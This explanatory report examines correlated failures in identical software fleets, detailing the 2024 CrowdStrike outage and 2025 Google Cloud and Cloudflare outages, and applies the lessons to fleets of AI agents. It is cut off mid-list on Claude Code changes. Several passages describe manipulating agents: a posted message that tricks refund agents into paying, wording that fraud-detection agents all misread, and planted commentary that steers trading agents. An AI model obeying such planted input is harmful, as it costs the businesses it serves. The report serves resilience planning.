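# Simultaneous fleet-wide software updates: the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage and its lessons for AI agents

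## Why identical software fails together

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty content update to its software on customers' computers, crashing Windows machines around the world. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines but enough to disrupt many critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed.

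Those machines formed a *fleet*: a set of units that run the same software and take changes from the same source. A taxi company's driverless cars are a fleet, and many AI agents also run in fleets. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools or controls with limited human direction. A retailer that runs a thousand copies of one customer-service agent, each able to look up orders and issue refunds, has a fleet of a thousand. The retailer can improve all thousand agents at once by correcting their shared instructions, but a mistake in those instructions spreads just as fast.

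### Independent and correlated failure

Light bulbs in a large building burn out independently, at different times, so a caretaker can keep up with a small box of spares. A power cut darkens every bulb at once, and spares don't help. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many units fail together because they share a cause.

Suppose each of the retailer's thousand agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, an average of 10 fail each day. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3. Most days have between 7 and 13 failures, and only one or two days in a thousand have more than 20. The chance that all thousand fail on the same day is 0.01^1000, which is effectively zero.

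If every failure instead comes from one shared cause, with the same 1% chance per day, all thousand agents fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. The average is still 10 failures a day, and each agent still fails on 1% of days, so watching a single agent or comparing average failure rates wouldn't distinguish the two fleets. But the standard deviation is now about 100, and the retailer has to plan for a day with no working agents.

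Most real fleets lie somewhere between these cases. Let *N* be the number of agents, *p* the chance that each one fails, and *ρ* the average correlation between the failures of any two agents (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together). The variance of the share of the fleet that fails, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*]

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply the same decomposition to trading agents built on language models. The part divided by *N* shrinks as the fleet grows. The lone *ρ* does not, and it sets a floor that no number of extra agents can lower. With *p* at 1%, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures comes out as follows:

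| Average correlation (*ρ*) | 1,000 agents (average 10 failures) | 100,000 agents (average 1,000 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 995 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 3,147 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 9,950 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice between any two agents. In a fleet of 100,000 it makes the typical daily swing about as large as the average itself, whereas with independent failures the swing would be about 3% of the average. (The standard deviation alone does not show what the bad days look like. The same figure can come from frequent moderate trouble or from rare disasters.)

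Shared causes also undermine backups. If two agents each fail on 1% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on only one task in 10,000. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether failures are independent, using 18,000 short missions, each passed from one agent to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. For two independent agents with a 1% failure rate, the figure would be about 0.5%. The experiment used one fairly small open model and gave both instances the same mission, so it measures shared failures on a single task. A fleet working on many different tasks would probably show much weaker correlation. The result is still a strong reason not to count a second copy of a model as an independent check.

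### Common changes and common triggers

Identical units can go wrong at the same moment because somebody changed them all, or because something happened to them all.

A *common change* is an update that reaches every unit, such as CrowdStrike's update of July 2024. Similarly, a retailer might add a sentence to the instructions of its thousand AI agents at noon, telling them to be generous with customers who complain twice. By 12:05, all of the agents could be paying refunds they should refuse.

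A *common trigger* is an outside event that many identical units respond to in the same way, whether or not they were recently updated. For example, someone might discover a message that gets the retailer's agent to give a full refund, and post it online. Thousands of customers could paste it into the chat that afternoon, and the agents would grant the refunds even though their software had not changed since the previous week, when they worked properly.

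Driverless cars may be a real example of identical software failing together. The Associated Press, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), reported that three Waymo cars entered the same active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November 2026. All three made the same error on the same unusual stretch of road, which is consistent with a common trigger whether or not Waymo had recently updated them.

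A common trigger often exposes a *latent defect*, an installed fault that does nothing until a particular input or event sets it off. Updates can also expose latent defects. Microsoft, describing how it manages its Azure cloud service, warns that any configuration change risks activating a defect already in the code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 crash to a flaw that was already in the sensor when the new content arrived. Since the defect can be old in both cases, an update failure differs from other common-trigger failures in that its trigger comes through the operator's own update channel.

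The operator of a fleet can choose when to make a common change, slow it down or undo it, but the retailer does not choose when a refund trick goes viral. Undoing the latest update also does not help if the previous version is vulnerable to the same trick.

### Releasing a change in stages

Timing protected some machines in the July outage. CrowdStrike reported that machines that were offline during the 78 minutes when it was distributing the faulty content, and connected afterwards, never received it and kept working. In a *staged rollout*, the operator uses timing deliberately, releasing a change to successively larger parts of the fleet and checking the results before each step. The retailer might give its new instructions to 10 agents on Monday, 100 on Wednesday and the remaining 890 the following week.

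The 10 agents that go first are the *canary*. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment together with an evaluation of it, and calls the rest of the service the "control". The operator learns nothing from a small first release unless somebody compares it with the units that did not change. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles. Deploying it first to a canary that handles 5% of the traffic means that 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%. Those failures are barely visible in the overall error rate, so engineers see the problem plainly only when they plot the two versions separately.

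*Rings* are groups that receive a change one after another. Microsoft's guidance for developers describes a large internal team that uses five. Ring 0 is the company's own staff, who tolerate bugs and find most of those that users would notice. Ring 1 adds customers at one small data centre who use a wide range of features, to cover areas the team does not test much. Ring 2 adds public accounts, preferably free ones, at a larger data centre, where problems of scale begin to appear. Ring 3 adds large internal accounts and European customers, and ring 4 adds everyone else. Each ring exposes the change to conditions that the earlier ones lacked.

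*Bake time* is the wait after each stage of a rollout, when evidence of trouble can accumulate. Microsoft's guidance suggests that 24 hours is enough for most latent bugs to appear, provided the period includes the busiest hours. Its Azure engineers explain that office workers may log on in the morning and gamers in the evening, so a change that has run only from nine to five has not been tested under gamers' use. Similarly, the retailer's canary might run all week without ever handling the Saturday rush of returns.

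Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* describes *rollback* as undoing the changes and going back to the last configuration known to work. The retailer can easily roll back its agents' instructions by restoring Friday's text, but that does not reverse the refunds the agents paid in the meantime.

After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted the full set of staged-rollout practices for the type of content that had caused it. The company releases new content that passes canary testing to progressively larger groups of machines, waits after each expansion to see whether problems appear, and rolls the content back if they do. These practices limit how many machines receive a bad change before somebody notices, but they don't make a bad change less likely. They therefore depend on faults appearing early and in a small group, as a crash on startup readily does.

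### What AI agents share and what still varies

Faults in AI agents often show themselves less clearly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent as a language model combined with surrounding software such as tools, communication protocols and memory. In a fleet of copies, several of these parts are usually identical:

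- the model itself
- the system prompt, which is the standing text of instructions that precedes every task
- the tool definitions, which describe the actions available to the agent and how to call them
- the safety filters, which block certain inputs or outputs

An edit to any of them can alter the behaviour of every agent that uses it.

Agents from different companies also share model families. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that nearly all rely on three: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each family contains many versions, so two products that use the same family are less alike than two copies of the retailer's agent. But different families are not fully independent, since models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to work cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts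 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

Agents running identical software can still be working on different tasks, such as a lost parcel and a broken kettle. Each also has its own context, meaning the conversation so far and any documents or records it has retrieved. Even the same request can lead to different actions, because a language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and the software usually samples from them at random.

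Because of this variation, a shared fault may raise the rate of bad actions without causing any crashes. Suppose each of the thousand agents handles one refund request a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and a careless edit to the system prompt raises that to 3%. The fleet now makes about 30 mistakes a day instead of 10, while about 970 agents still do their work correctly. The mistakes look as scattered as before, even though every agent's error rate rose at the same moment. In July 2024, any single crashed machine would have been enough to reveal the problem, but a canary of 10 refund agents has about a 74% chance of making no mistakes on its first day with the bad prompt.

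Ross and colleagues produced a shift of this kind in a simulated market, using a common trigger and no update. In each run, the trading agents all used the same model. When they received harmless, mixed market commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent, in every round, eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents kept trading, and in markets made up entirely of them, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the baseline. This was a harsh test, because the commentary explicitly told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and no real news feed is so unanimous. Similar behaviour also helped when the agents'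 information was sound, as prices then tracked the true value better as such agents took a larger share of the market.

Sometimes an input triggers a weakness that all the agents share, and then the variation between them gives little protection. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse" and illustrate it with an invented fraud-detection system. Its five agents, which do jobs such as monitoring transactions and scoring risks, are all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model consistently misreads, and all five agents miss it. Worse, because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate.

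Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain why this sort of sameness may be hard to avoid. Leading models cost so much to train that only well-funded organisations can make them, so a very large number of agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. Those agents then share failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Overlapping training data could strengthen the effect, as could training new models on text that older models wrote. Hammond and colleagues also note that good results from an agent tested alone do not show how a population of them will behave, because agents trained in the same way may not fail independently. They add that a developer's update could inadvertently connect or disconnect a vast number of agents and applications that depend on its model.

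Hammond and colleagues base their argument on the economics of training, not on a count of failures, and they acknowledge as counterevidence that new developers have recently arrived with cheaper models of similar quality. The concentration that the *AI Agent Index* found a year later suggests that these newcomers had not yet changed much, at least among the most widely used products. Hammond and colleagues propose using more varied agents and underlying models, watching for correlated behaviour, and releasing new technologies and model updates gradually. Gradual release is a form of staged rollout, and it helps when the failure comes from a change shared across the fleet. When something triggers a failure in a fleet that nobody has changed, an operator has to rely on the other two measures, noticing quickly that many agents are making the same mistake and having some agents that do not make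 it.

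## What happened in the CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's customers install its sensor on laptops, desktops and servers to detect and block attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and every other program. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), many security companies work there because a kernel program can observe the whole machine, start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary applications, and resist attempts to switch it off. But kernel code can't fail and restart like a normal application. When a word processor tries to read memory that isn't there, Windows closes only the word processor, but when a kernel driver does it, Windows stops the whole computer and shows a blue screen.

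### Sensor code and Rapid Response Content

CrowdStrike could change the sensor's behaviour either by releasing a new version with new code or by sending existing versions new *Rapid Response Content*, which lists patterns of activity to look for.

The code in each sensor version includes *template types*, which define the fields that a detection rule can use. Engineers write a rule, called a *template instance*, by specifying patterns for those fields. They send the instances to customers' machines as content, bundled in a *channel file*. There, a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares the patterns with what the machine is doing.

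CrowdStrike describes Rapid Response Content as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". Attackers change their methods quickly, and this content let the company look for a new technique without rewriting its driver. Testifying for CrowdStrike at a congressional hearing, Meyers (2024) said in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that the company updates its code less often but sends out new configurations rapidly as threats evolve.

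Code and content also had very different safeguards. A new sensor version went through automated and manual tests and Microsoft's certification programme for Windows drivers. CrowdStrike then released it in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could set any part of their fleet to stay one or two versions behind the latest. New content passed through an automated checking program and then went to customers' machines without a staged release. The version setting did not apply to content, so a hospital that kept its computers two versions behind to avoid new faults still received new content at the same time as everyone else.

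Data can determine what code does. CrowdStrike's driver code was the same on 19 July as the day before, but the new file made it follow a path it had never taken on a customer's machine. An AI agent's system prompt is also data that can change what the agent does without any change to its code.

### The missing twenty-first input

On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a template type for detecting attacks that abuse *named pipes*, a Windows feature that programs on the same computer use to communicate. The template type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code that collected the data supplied only 20.

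For nearly five months the mismatch did no harm. Every template instance that CrowdStrike sent out had a *wildcard* in the 21st field, meaning a pattern that accepts anything, so the interpreter had no need to look at the 21st value. On 19 July the company released two more instances, and one of them had a specific pattern in that field. On each machine that received them, the crash then happened as follows:

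1. Windows notified the sensor's driver of some named pipe activity.
2. The driver prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, each leading to one of the inputs.
3. Following the new content, the interpreter went to the 21st entry. The code did not check how long the list was, so it picked up whatever happened to lie in memory just after the end.
4. The code checked that this value was not zero, treated it as an address and tried to read from it. The address did not lead to valid memory.
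5. Windows halted the computer.

Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. Microsoft independently confirmed it from customers' crash reports and found that the machines had opened the channel file. Microsoft did not trace how the file's contents led to the bad read, so that part of the explanation comes from CrowdStrike. But the memory contents that CrowdStrike published from one crashed machine show it quite directly, with 20 valid addresses in a row followed by an invalid one.

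According to CrowdStrike's full analysis, the update's content matched the definition of its template type, which specified 21 inputs, but the sensor code supplied only 20. Checking the content against the definition would therefore always give a pass. CrowdStrike's shorter *Executive Summary* (2024) says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which can mislead readers into thinking the update was malformed.

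### Why every check missed the fault

CrowdStrike could first have caught the mismatch when it built version 7.11, but its build tools did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of inputs in the code.

Engineers then tested the new template type by hand and with automated tests, which covered every supported version of Windows. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, meant to represent normal use, and checked that the right data flowed through and produced the right alerts. An engineer had chosen the test content manually and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time, so the tests never tried the kind of non-wildcard value that later triggered the crash.

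On 5 March CrowdStrike stress-tested the new template type on a range of operating systems and workloads to see whether it would disrupt or slow down a machine. The test used a template instance that matched any possible value. This was a sensible way to look for overload, but such an instance is also the least likely to reveal a missing input.

The company released the first real content for the template type the same day, and three more instances between 8 and 24 April. CrowdStrike reported that all four performed as expected. They too had wildcards in the 21st field, so months of running without problems on customers' machines were no evidence of what would happen when a rule used that field.

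The last check before release was the Content Validator, a program that compares new content with the definition of its template type. The definition listed 21 fields and the new content used 21, so the validator passed it. CrowdStrike later called this a logic error, because the validator should have accounted for the number of inputs the sensor actually supplied.

CrowdStrike did not run the new instances through the interpreter before sending them out. It relied on the March stress test, the validator and the success of the earlier content. These checks could fail together, as machines can, because the stress test and the earlier content had the same wildcard, and the validator was built on the assumption that turned out to be wrong. Trying the new channel file on one test computer would have been more useful than all three, because the computer would have crashed the next time Windows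 reported named pipe activity.

A staged rollout would also have exposed the fault, though it would still have crashed the first small group of machines. CrowdStrike already staged its sensor releases, but it justified treating content differently by the need for speed. Meyers argued that defenders have to observe, decide and act faster than their adversaries. That is a good reason to rush out protection against an attack in progress, but it hardly applies to this update, which CrowdStrike described as a routine release to gather data on *possible* new attack techniques. A few hours' delay would probably have done customers very little harm.

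The industry had also faced this risk before. At the hearing where Meyers appeared, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that a faulty update from the security company Symantec had caused blue screens in 2007 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, removed code from the kernel and built a way to restore machines to a working state automatically.

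### Seventy-eight minutes to revert, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike released the faulty content at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, which was early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. It reverted the change at 05:27 UTC. The content reached only Windows machines that were running version 7.11 or later of the Falcon sensor and were online between those times. Mac and Linux machines did not crash.

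CrowdStrike stopped the fault from spreading by reverting the update, which also made a good file available for download. But machines that had crashed still had the bad file on disk. When one restarted, the sensor's driver loaded early, read the bad file and could crash the machine again before it had connected to the network and downloaded the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) therefore recommended plugging the machine into a wired network before restarting it, because a wired connection starts much faster than Wi-Fi.

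If a machine crashed before it could download the corrected file, somebody had to start it in a special recovery mode, find the faulty channel file and delete it. This took little time per machine, but a technician often had to do it in person, or talk a remote worker through it, one machine at a time. The repair was harder on disks encrypted with BitLocker, which is built into Windows and used by many companies, because a technician might need a 48-digit recovery key, different for every machine, to reach the files. Some organisations couldn't get at their keys because they had stored them on Windows servers that the same fault had crashed.

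Administrators of virtual machines, which run as software in a data centre, had more options. They could detach the virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file and put the disk back. They could also restore a copy of the machine saved before 04:09. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by Parametrix, which insures businesses against technology outages, found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those based in the cloud.

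CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. The next day it added the faulty file to its list of known bad files, which could rescue some machines that were still crashing repeatedly if they had a strong network connection. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery and issued a repair tool (Microsoft, 2024). Criminals took advantage of the confusion, and CrowdStrike warned customers about a fake recovery manual and a fake sensor update, both of which installed malicious software.

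CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, compared with before the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the fleet as a whole was close to normal by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service was probably lower on both dates.

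### The damage

Microsoft estimated the day after the outage that 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of Windows machines, were affected. It could not get an exact count from crash reports because it samples them and collects them only from customers who choose to share them.

In Portland, Oregon, the outage hit more than half of the city's computer systems, and emergency dispatchers had to track calls by hand, according to ABC News' *Tech outage latest*. Swalwell told the hearing that hospitals had cancelled operations.

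Estimates of the number of flights cancelled on the day of the outage vary with when the count was made. A widely quoted figure of 5,078, or 4.6% of the flights scheduled worldwide that day, appears to be a running total. Business Travel News' *Severe Technical Issue Disrupts Flights Globally*, published during the outage, gave 5,117, also 4.6%, from the aviation data company Cirium. Aviation News reported that Cirium's count for the day later rose to about 6,855, or roughly 6%.

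US airlines provide a rough natural experiment because only some of them used CrowdStrike. By Friday afternoon, Delta and its regional affiliates had cancelled more than 1,100 flights, United more than 500 and American 450. Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, had each cancelled fewer than six, ABC News reported. The airlines differ in many other ways, but ordinary differences could hardly explain such a large gap.

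The best-known estimate of the cost is in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies by revenue, leaving out Microsoft, and puts about a quarter of them among those affected. Losses varied enormously between industries:

| Industry | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | $1.94 billion |
| Banking | $1.15 billion |
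| Airlines (six companies) | about $860 million |
| Manufacturing (130 companies) | $36 million |
| All industries | $5.4 billion |

Parametrix produced these figures with a financial model within five days of the outage, before the companies had reported their own losses. It also sells insurance against technology failures, so it has some interest in drawing attention to their cost. But the estimate leaves out smaller companies, governments, businesses in other countries, and the indirect losses of anyone who depended on an affected company, so the worldwide cost was probably well above $5.4 billion.

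Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the losses it estimated in total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube forecast insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion, respectively, according to Fortune (2024).

Delta's own accounts provide a partial check on the model. The airline told its regulator that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, which added $170 million in expenses but saved $50 million on fuel (Board Cybersecurity, 2024). It also expected to lose $380 million in revenue, mostly through refunds and compensation (Fortune, 2024). The net cost comes to about $500 million, more than half of what Parametrix had estimated for all six airlines together. Parametrix may have underestimated the airlines' losses, or Delta may have suffered far more than its competitors.

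Delta took longer to recover than other major US airlines. It said that week that over half of its computer systems ran Windows, and that staff had to repair each affected system manually and then synchronise the applications (Fortune, 2024). Its crew-tracking program was running again by late morning on the first day but could not keep up with the backlog of changes. Even with the program restored, pilots and cabin crew were in the wrong cities, and flights that had an aircraft could still lack a crew. Delta and CrowdStrike have since fought in court over who was responsible.

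### CrowdStrike's six findings and fixes

CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis on 6 August 2024, with six findings. Some of the fixes were already in use, and the company gave dates for the others.

| What CrowdStrike found | What it changed | Status on 6 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Its build tools did not compare the number of fields in a template type with the number of inputs in the sensor code | The tools now make this comparison, and a check of all other template types found no further mismatch | In use since 27 July |
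| The Content Interpreter did not check that an input existed before reading it | The interpreter now checks, and the sensor code supplies all 21 inputs | Due to reach all Windows sensors from version 7.11 up by 9 August |
| Tests of template types covered too few kinds of pattern | Automated tests now try a specific pattern, not just a wildcard, in every field | Complete |
| The Content Validator wrongly assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs | New checks reject content that uses more fields than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August, with a temporary rule allowing only wildcards in the 21st field |
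| CrowdStrike did not test each new template instance in the interpreter | Every new instance now goes through testing before release | Complete |
| Rapid Response Content had no staged rollout | New content goes to a canary and then to successive rings, and customers can control where and when they receive it | In use, with finer customer controls to follow |

Almost any one of these changes would have prevented the outage or made it much smaller, but some would be more useful than others against future faults. The build-tool comparison and the new validator rules catch little besides a wrong number of inputs. Checking that an input exists before reading it is more robust, because it protects the machine even when bad content passes every earlier test.

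The staged rollout is the only one of the six measures that doesn't depend on someone predicting what might go wrong. CrowdStrike intends it to catch crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false alarms. The company also hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code and the whole process from development to release, because its own engineers had written both the faulty code and the tests that missed it.

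Customer control lets the people who know what each machine is for make part of the decision. An airline can let office laptops take new content immediately and delay it on the computers that schedule its crews. During the delay, the scheduling computers lack the new detections, and an attacker may already be using a technique those detections cover. The airline also learns little from its laptops if the scheduling computers run different software or handle much heavier loads. For the delay to offer real protection, the airline has to include a few critical machines in the early group and accept that they might crash.

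## Finding every route by which a change can reach all agents at once

CrowdStrike's staged releases covered its sensor code but not the content that caused the outage. A staged rollout protects a fleet only from the changes it covers. An operator therefore has to start by listing every route by which a change can reach the units, including routes that nobody thinks of as software updates. In 2025, Google and Cloudflare both had worldwide outages because other kinds of change skipped their careful, gradual process for releasing software.

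### Google Cloud and the blank fields

Before Google Cloud carries out a customer's request, a program called Service Control checks that the customer is authorised and has not used up its quota. A separate copy runs in each region and reads its policies from a database there. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added code for extra quota checks on 29 May 2025 and released it region by region. The faulty part of the code ran only if a policy called for it, and none did yet, so the rollout reached every region without triggering the fault.

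At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google enforces quotas worldwide, so the database copies policies to all regions within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the policy and crashed because the new code could not handle the blank fields. It then restarted and crashed again.

Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had shipped the new code with a "red button" to turn it off, and within 40 minutes they had turned it off everywhere. But the policy had reached every region before anyone could have looked at the first error, so even a very fast response could shorten the outage but not confine it to part of the fleet.

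During recovery, so many copies of Service Control restarted together in the larger regions that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Programs usually avoid this with *randomised exponential backoff*. After a failed attempt, each program waits for a random time before trying again and lengthens the wait, typically doubling it, after each further failure, so the attempts spread out. Service Control had no adequate version of this, so engineers had to hold back the restarts, and one large region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Some Google products took longer, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* put the whole disruption at about seven hours.

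Google concluded that a *feature flag*, a switch that enables new code for a few projects at a time, would have caught the fault. That is true only if some of the early projects had used policies that ran the new code. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere before anyone wrote such a policy, the result would have been the same as with the region-by-region release. Google also made a promise that deals with the cause more directly, which was to audit every system that uses globally copied data and make the copying gradual, even where the business wants all regions to match almost instantly.

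### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, passing on requests and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A configuration file lists the model's inputs, called features. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

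In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025), the company's chief executive, traced the outage to a change that had nothing to do with bots. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. A query that had listed one set of tables now also listed the underlying tables, so it returned duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in size. The software that handles traffic normally used about 60 features and allowed at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the number of features must have more than tripled, and the software crashed because it couldn't handle the error.

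Engineers were making the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time, and the query gave a bad result only when it ran on an updated part. But every result went to the entire network, so for a time all of Cloudflare would fail, recover five minutes later when a good file arrived, and then fail again. The engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because of this pattern and partly because the company's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down too. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after they stopped generating new files and sent out an old one.

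Staging a change at its source is therefore not enough if the change's output later goes to everyone at once. The bot-detection file needed a separate staged rollout when it was sent to the network.

Cloudflare was also moving customers between two versions of its traffic software at the time. The bad file made the newer version return error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked many real visitors. An operator watching only for crashes would have missed this second failure.

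The next outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites, engineers began gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer for inspecting requests. An internal testing tool did not support the larger buffer and nobody needed it then, so the engineers switched the tool off through a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

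They switched it off with a *killswitch*, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The killswitch had worked well in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on this type of rule. The older traffic software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none, and returned errors. The change took full effect within a minute, two minutes before automated alerts led the company to declare an incident. Affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

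The outage that day came from a small supporting change sent through an emergency control, while the main change went out in stages and did no harm. Killswitches, overrides and repair scripts usually have wide reach and get little testing, so the inventory should include them too.

### Old code and new data

In all four outages, a latent defect in installed code met data that had not gone through a staged release.

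| Outage | Latent defect in the code | Data that set it off | How the data spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Read an input without checking that it existed | A rule that used the 21st input field | To every eligible machine online during 78 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Could not handle blank fields | A policy with blank fields | Worldwide within seconds |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Crashed on more than 200 features | A file with duplicate rows | To the whole network, every five minutes |
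| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Looked for the results of a skipped rule | A setting that disabled a testing tool | To the whole network within seconds |

A staged rollout tests new code only with the data that exists at the time. If the data later changes, the earlier rollout is no evidence that the code works with the new data. Google's code had been in place for two weeks when it failed, CrowdStrike's for nearly five months, and the Cloudflare code that failed in December for many years.

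These companies had reasons for sending data quickly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan after the two outages, explains that new software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers. Configuration changes went everywhere through a system called Quicksilver, which reaches 90% of servers within seconds. Customers value that speed when changing their own settings, as do security teams during an attack. However, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

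In 2026 Cloudflare finished Snapstone, a system for releasing configuration changes the way it releases code. According to Cloudflare, Snapstone bundles a change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the health of the servers that have it, and reverses it automatically if they deteriorate. A team can define almost anything as a package, from a data file like November's to a single control flag like December's. Teams could already stage configuration changes, but each had to build much of the tooling itself, and many did not. Now a team that finds a dangerous route can use Snapstone for changes made through it, without designing a new process. Cloudflare still has to find the route first, and it says only that configuration changes avoid instant release "in most cases".

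An official process can also have gaps. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a service that directs internet traffic to applications, had an outage in October 2025 after an incompatible configuration spread worldwide. Microsoft's protections should have blocked it, but a software defect let deployments bypass them, according to the company's account in InfoQ (2025). An inventory that simply copied the release policy would have marked this route as safe. After the outage, Microsoft blocked configuration changes from 29 October to 5 November while it added safeguards.

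### The routes into a fleet of AI agents

An AI agent is unusually exposed to changes in data because almost everything that shapes its behaviour is data, including its *weights* (the numbers produced by training) and all the text it reads before acting. The weights change rarely and usually through a formal process, but the text may change many times a day. A *pinned version* stays the same until the customer chooses to change it, but pinning fixes only the specified component.

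| Route | Who controls it | How fast a change spreads | Can the operator stage or pin it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or the operator if it hosts an open model | As fast as servers load the new weights | Yes, if the operator hosts the model or the provider offers fixed versions, until the provider retires them |
| A model name that points to the latest version | The model provider | At the next request after the provider redirects the name | Not under that name; the operator can switch to the name of a fixed version if there is one |
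| Agent software and default settings | The vendor of the agent product | At the next automatic update, or at once if the setting is on a server | Usually, if automatic updates can be turned off; rarely for settings on the vendor's servers |
| System prompt | The operator, or the vendor of a ready-made agent | At the next task or conversation | Yes for the operator's own prompt; a vendor's prompt may change with the product |
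| Tool descriptions, and the tools behind them | Whoever runs the tool's server | The next time an agent loads or uses the tool | Partly: the operator can hold an approved description, but the tool itself may still change |
| Safety filters | Usually the model provider, sometimes the operator | At the next request | Yes for the operator's own filters; seldom for the provider's |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the source, which for the web means almost anyone | At the next search, or when the search index refreshes | Yes for an internal collection with dated copies; no for live web pages |
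| Shared memory | Every agent, user or program that can write to it | The next time an agent reads the entry | Yes, by giving groups of agents separate copies, which also stops them learning from one another |
| Instructions or skills fetched from a server | The server's owner, or someone who breaks in | Within one fetching interval | Yes, if agents use a reviewed local copy; no, if they follow the live version |

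Suppose the retailer tests a new system prompt on 10 of its thousand agents, and during the test its model provider points the general model name at a new version. All thousand agents change together, so comparing the 10 with the other 990 won't reveal any harm from the new model, however large. The staged rollout still roughly tests the prompt, but it doesn't protect against the model change. A developer can also replace the model behind a familiar product name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

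Safety filters, like CrowdStrike's content, need quick updates. People keep finding new ways to trick a model, so operators always have a reason to skip the stages of a rollout. An overbroad filter could block harmless refund requests in every conversation at once, and if the filter belongs to the provider, the retailer may have no version number to check for changes.

### Changes around the same model

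In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, complained that it had become worse. The models themselves were working normally through Anthropic's API, the interface that outside developers use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the surrounding product:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
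- On 26 March it released a change that should have deleted old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later step, so the agent kept working but lost track of why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
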